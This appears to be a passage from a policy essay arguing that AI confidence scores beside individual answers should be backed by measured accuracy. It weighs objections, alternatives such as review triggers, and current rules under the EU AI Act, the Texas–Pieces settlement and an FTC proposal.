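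Neither the directive nor the climate guidance requires a published track record. Under the directive, intelligence agencies must review their own reports but don't have to publish how often the events they called "very likely" happened. Climate authors can base a likelihood on expert judgement if they give a traceable account of their evidence. This leniency is reasonable because a panel that estimates sea levels in 2100 can't test its method on hundreds of similar cases, but a company whose system answers thousands of questions about alloys can test it on as many as it is willing to check.

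These precedents support allowing words with defined ranges, but AI companies would still have to measure accuracy. In the worked example, the label "likely correct: at least 80% in testing" would be justified because the lower limit of the interval is 81%. It would not be justified if 34 of 40 claims were correct, because the lower limit would then be under 80%.

### Objections and replies

A badly calibrated score can still help an engineer decide which claims to check first. The rule need not prevent this, because a system can sort claims by score without showing the score. Apple suggests ranking results as one way to imply confidence. Putting a claim at the top of a list doesn't suggest that it has a 90% chance of being right. But if the score ranks claims no better than chance, the order will waste the engineer's time.

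Another objection is that fluent prose conveys confidence with or without a number. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue that subtle inaccuracies in a confident tone are more dangerous than obvious hallucinations. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study also trusted longer explanations more, even when they were no more accurate. So if a company removes an inflated 97%, the answer may still sound too sure. That is a reason to expect only modest benefits from a ban, but it doesn't justify keeping the number, which makes the answer look as if someone had measured its reliability.

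Removing an honest 55% confidence score is harder to defend, because the low number might have been the only sign of doubt in a fluent answer. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (Zhao and Xu, 2025) recommends that systems tell users when a prediction is uncertain or rests on incomplete data. The rule could allow untested warnings and require evidence only for reassuring displays. But unfounded warnings also do harm. Participants in Fregosi and colleagues' study usually rejected correct advice when it was labelled low-confidence. Claims without a warning might also look safer than they are.

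A narrower exemption, limited to warnings that state a fact the reader can check, would avoid most of this. Examples are "no source found", "two data sheets disagree" and "this is a typical value and may not be the guaranteed minimum". Such warnings don't depend on a probability, and they direct the engineer to the problem.

A more practical objection is that the cost of testing might favour large companies. Testing five score bands with 400 claims each would require checking 2,000 claims. At ten minutes per claim and $60 an hour, that would take about 333 hours and cost about $20,000 for one subject and one model version. The tianpan.co post likewise calls for a separate test set for each type of task and a new test whenever the model changes. A judge model could do most of the checking, but the uncertainty in the results would then depend heavily on how many of its verdicts people had verified,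 as in Agnoli and colleagues' health audit.

The burden of testing may not fall mainly on small companies. A small company that sells an assistant for alloys needs to test one subject, while a company with a general assistant might need to test hundreds. Any company can also avoid the expense by not displaying confidence figures. Small companies would be at a disadvantage if customers preferred products with these figures and only the largest companies could afford to publish them. Shared test sets would reduce that disadvantage, as long as developers couldn't train their models on the answers.

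### Alternatives to a displayed score

A company can still use a score it hasn't defined. In the example of 200 claims, the 100 with higher scores contain 30 errors and the 100 with lower scores contain 45.

The company could put a "needs checking" label on the lower half. An engineer who checked every labelled claim would find the 45 errors there but accept the 30 in the other half. The proposed rule would apply to the label, because it indicates how sure the system is and is therefore a confidence display. The company would have to publish that 45% of the labelled claims and 30% of the unlabelled ones were wrong in testing, and few engineers would then treat an unlabelled claim as safe.

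If the system instead withheld the 100 lower-scored claims, it would avoid 45 errors but lose 55 correct claims, and 30% of its remaining claims would be wrong. Apple recommends withholding low-confidence results especially for suggestions users didn't ask for, where poor results annoy people. An engineer who needs a yield strength loses more when the system withholds it, though a link to the data sheet would make up for some of that.

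The company could also keep the score internal and use it to trigger a second search or a human review. Apple's Photos app does something similar when it recognises faces, displaying high-confidence matches and asking the user to confirm lower-confidence ones. If a second search corrected a third of the 45 errors without introducing new ones, 60 errors would remain in the 200 claims and the reader would lose no correct claims. This is probably the best use for an untested score, because a poor ranking mainly wastes computing or review time, and nobody mistakes the score for a probability.

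Each alternative needs a cut-off, and somebody has to test where to put it. None of them helps with the 30 errors that have high scores, which the engineer can find only by checking the claims.

### What current rules require

The EU's AI Act regulates statements about a whole system's accuracy, but its two main provisions on the subject have no specific rule for scores on single answers. *Article 15* requires providers of high-risk systems to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. *Article 13* adds known circumstances that may affect accuracy and, where applicable, information that helps deployers (the organisations that use the system) interpret its output, which could oblige a provider to explain what a confidence score means. Neither article requires a measured frequency for each score or bans a score that lacks one. *Recital 74*, part of the Act's explanatory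 text, urges providers to keep accuracy information free of "misunderstandings or misleading statements".

These duties cover only high-risk systems, and a general assistant that an engineer asks about a strap would probably not count as one. They also don't apply until December 2027 for a list of high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. Most of the technical standards that would show companies how to comply are still in development. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025) identifies open questions about both articles and attributes much of the difficulty to the range of systems and uses the Act covers.

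In the United States, the closest precedent is a 2024 settlement between Texas and Pieces Technologies, whose software drafts clinical summaries. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that at least four major Texas hospitals used the product. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, which Texas considered "likely inaccurate", according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. If the rate is per summary, then to be 95% confident that it was below the advertised figure, someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations.

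The settlement imposed no fine. It requires Pieces to disclose the "meaning or definition" of any such metric and the method used to calculate it, according to Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024). WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) says the duty lasts five years and covers marketing and advertising. Kelley Drye notes that Pieces can have a third party substantiate its claims instead. These terms resemble the parts of the proposed rule that require a defined event and a method of judging. But they bind only one company, and a score beside a single answer might not count as advertising.

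The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US law against deceptive business practices, has proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy. Zweifel-Keegan explains in *Consumers deserve the truth about AI systems* that developers could break that law if they tuned a model towards ideological objectives without disclosing them. The commission reasons that companies at least imply that their AI products give accurate answers. A company that shows a percentage beside a claim makes a more explicit promise, so a regulator could extend the same reasoning to undefined scores. However, the proposal is about hidden objectives and would not require a company to explain what its "94% sure" means.
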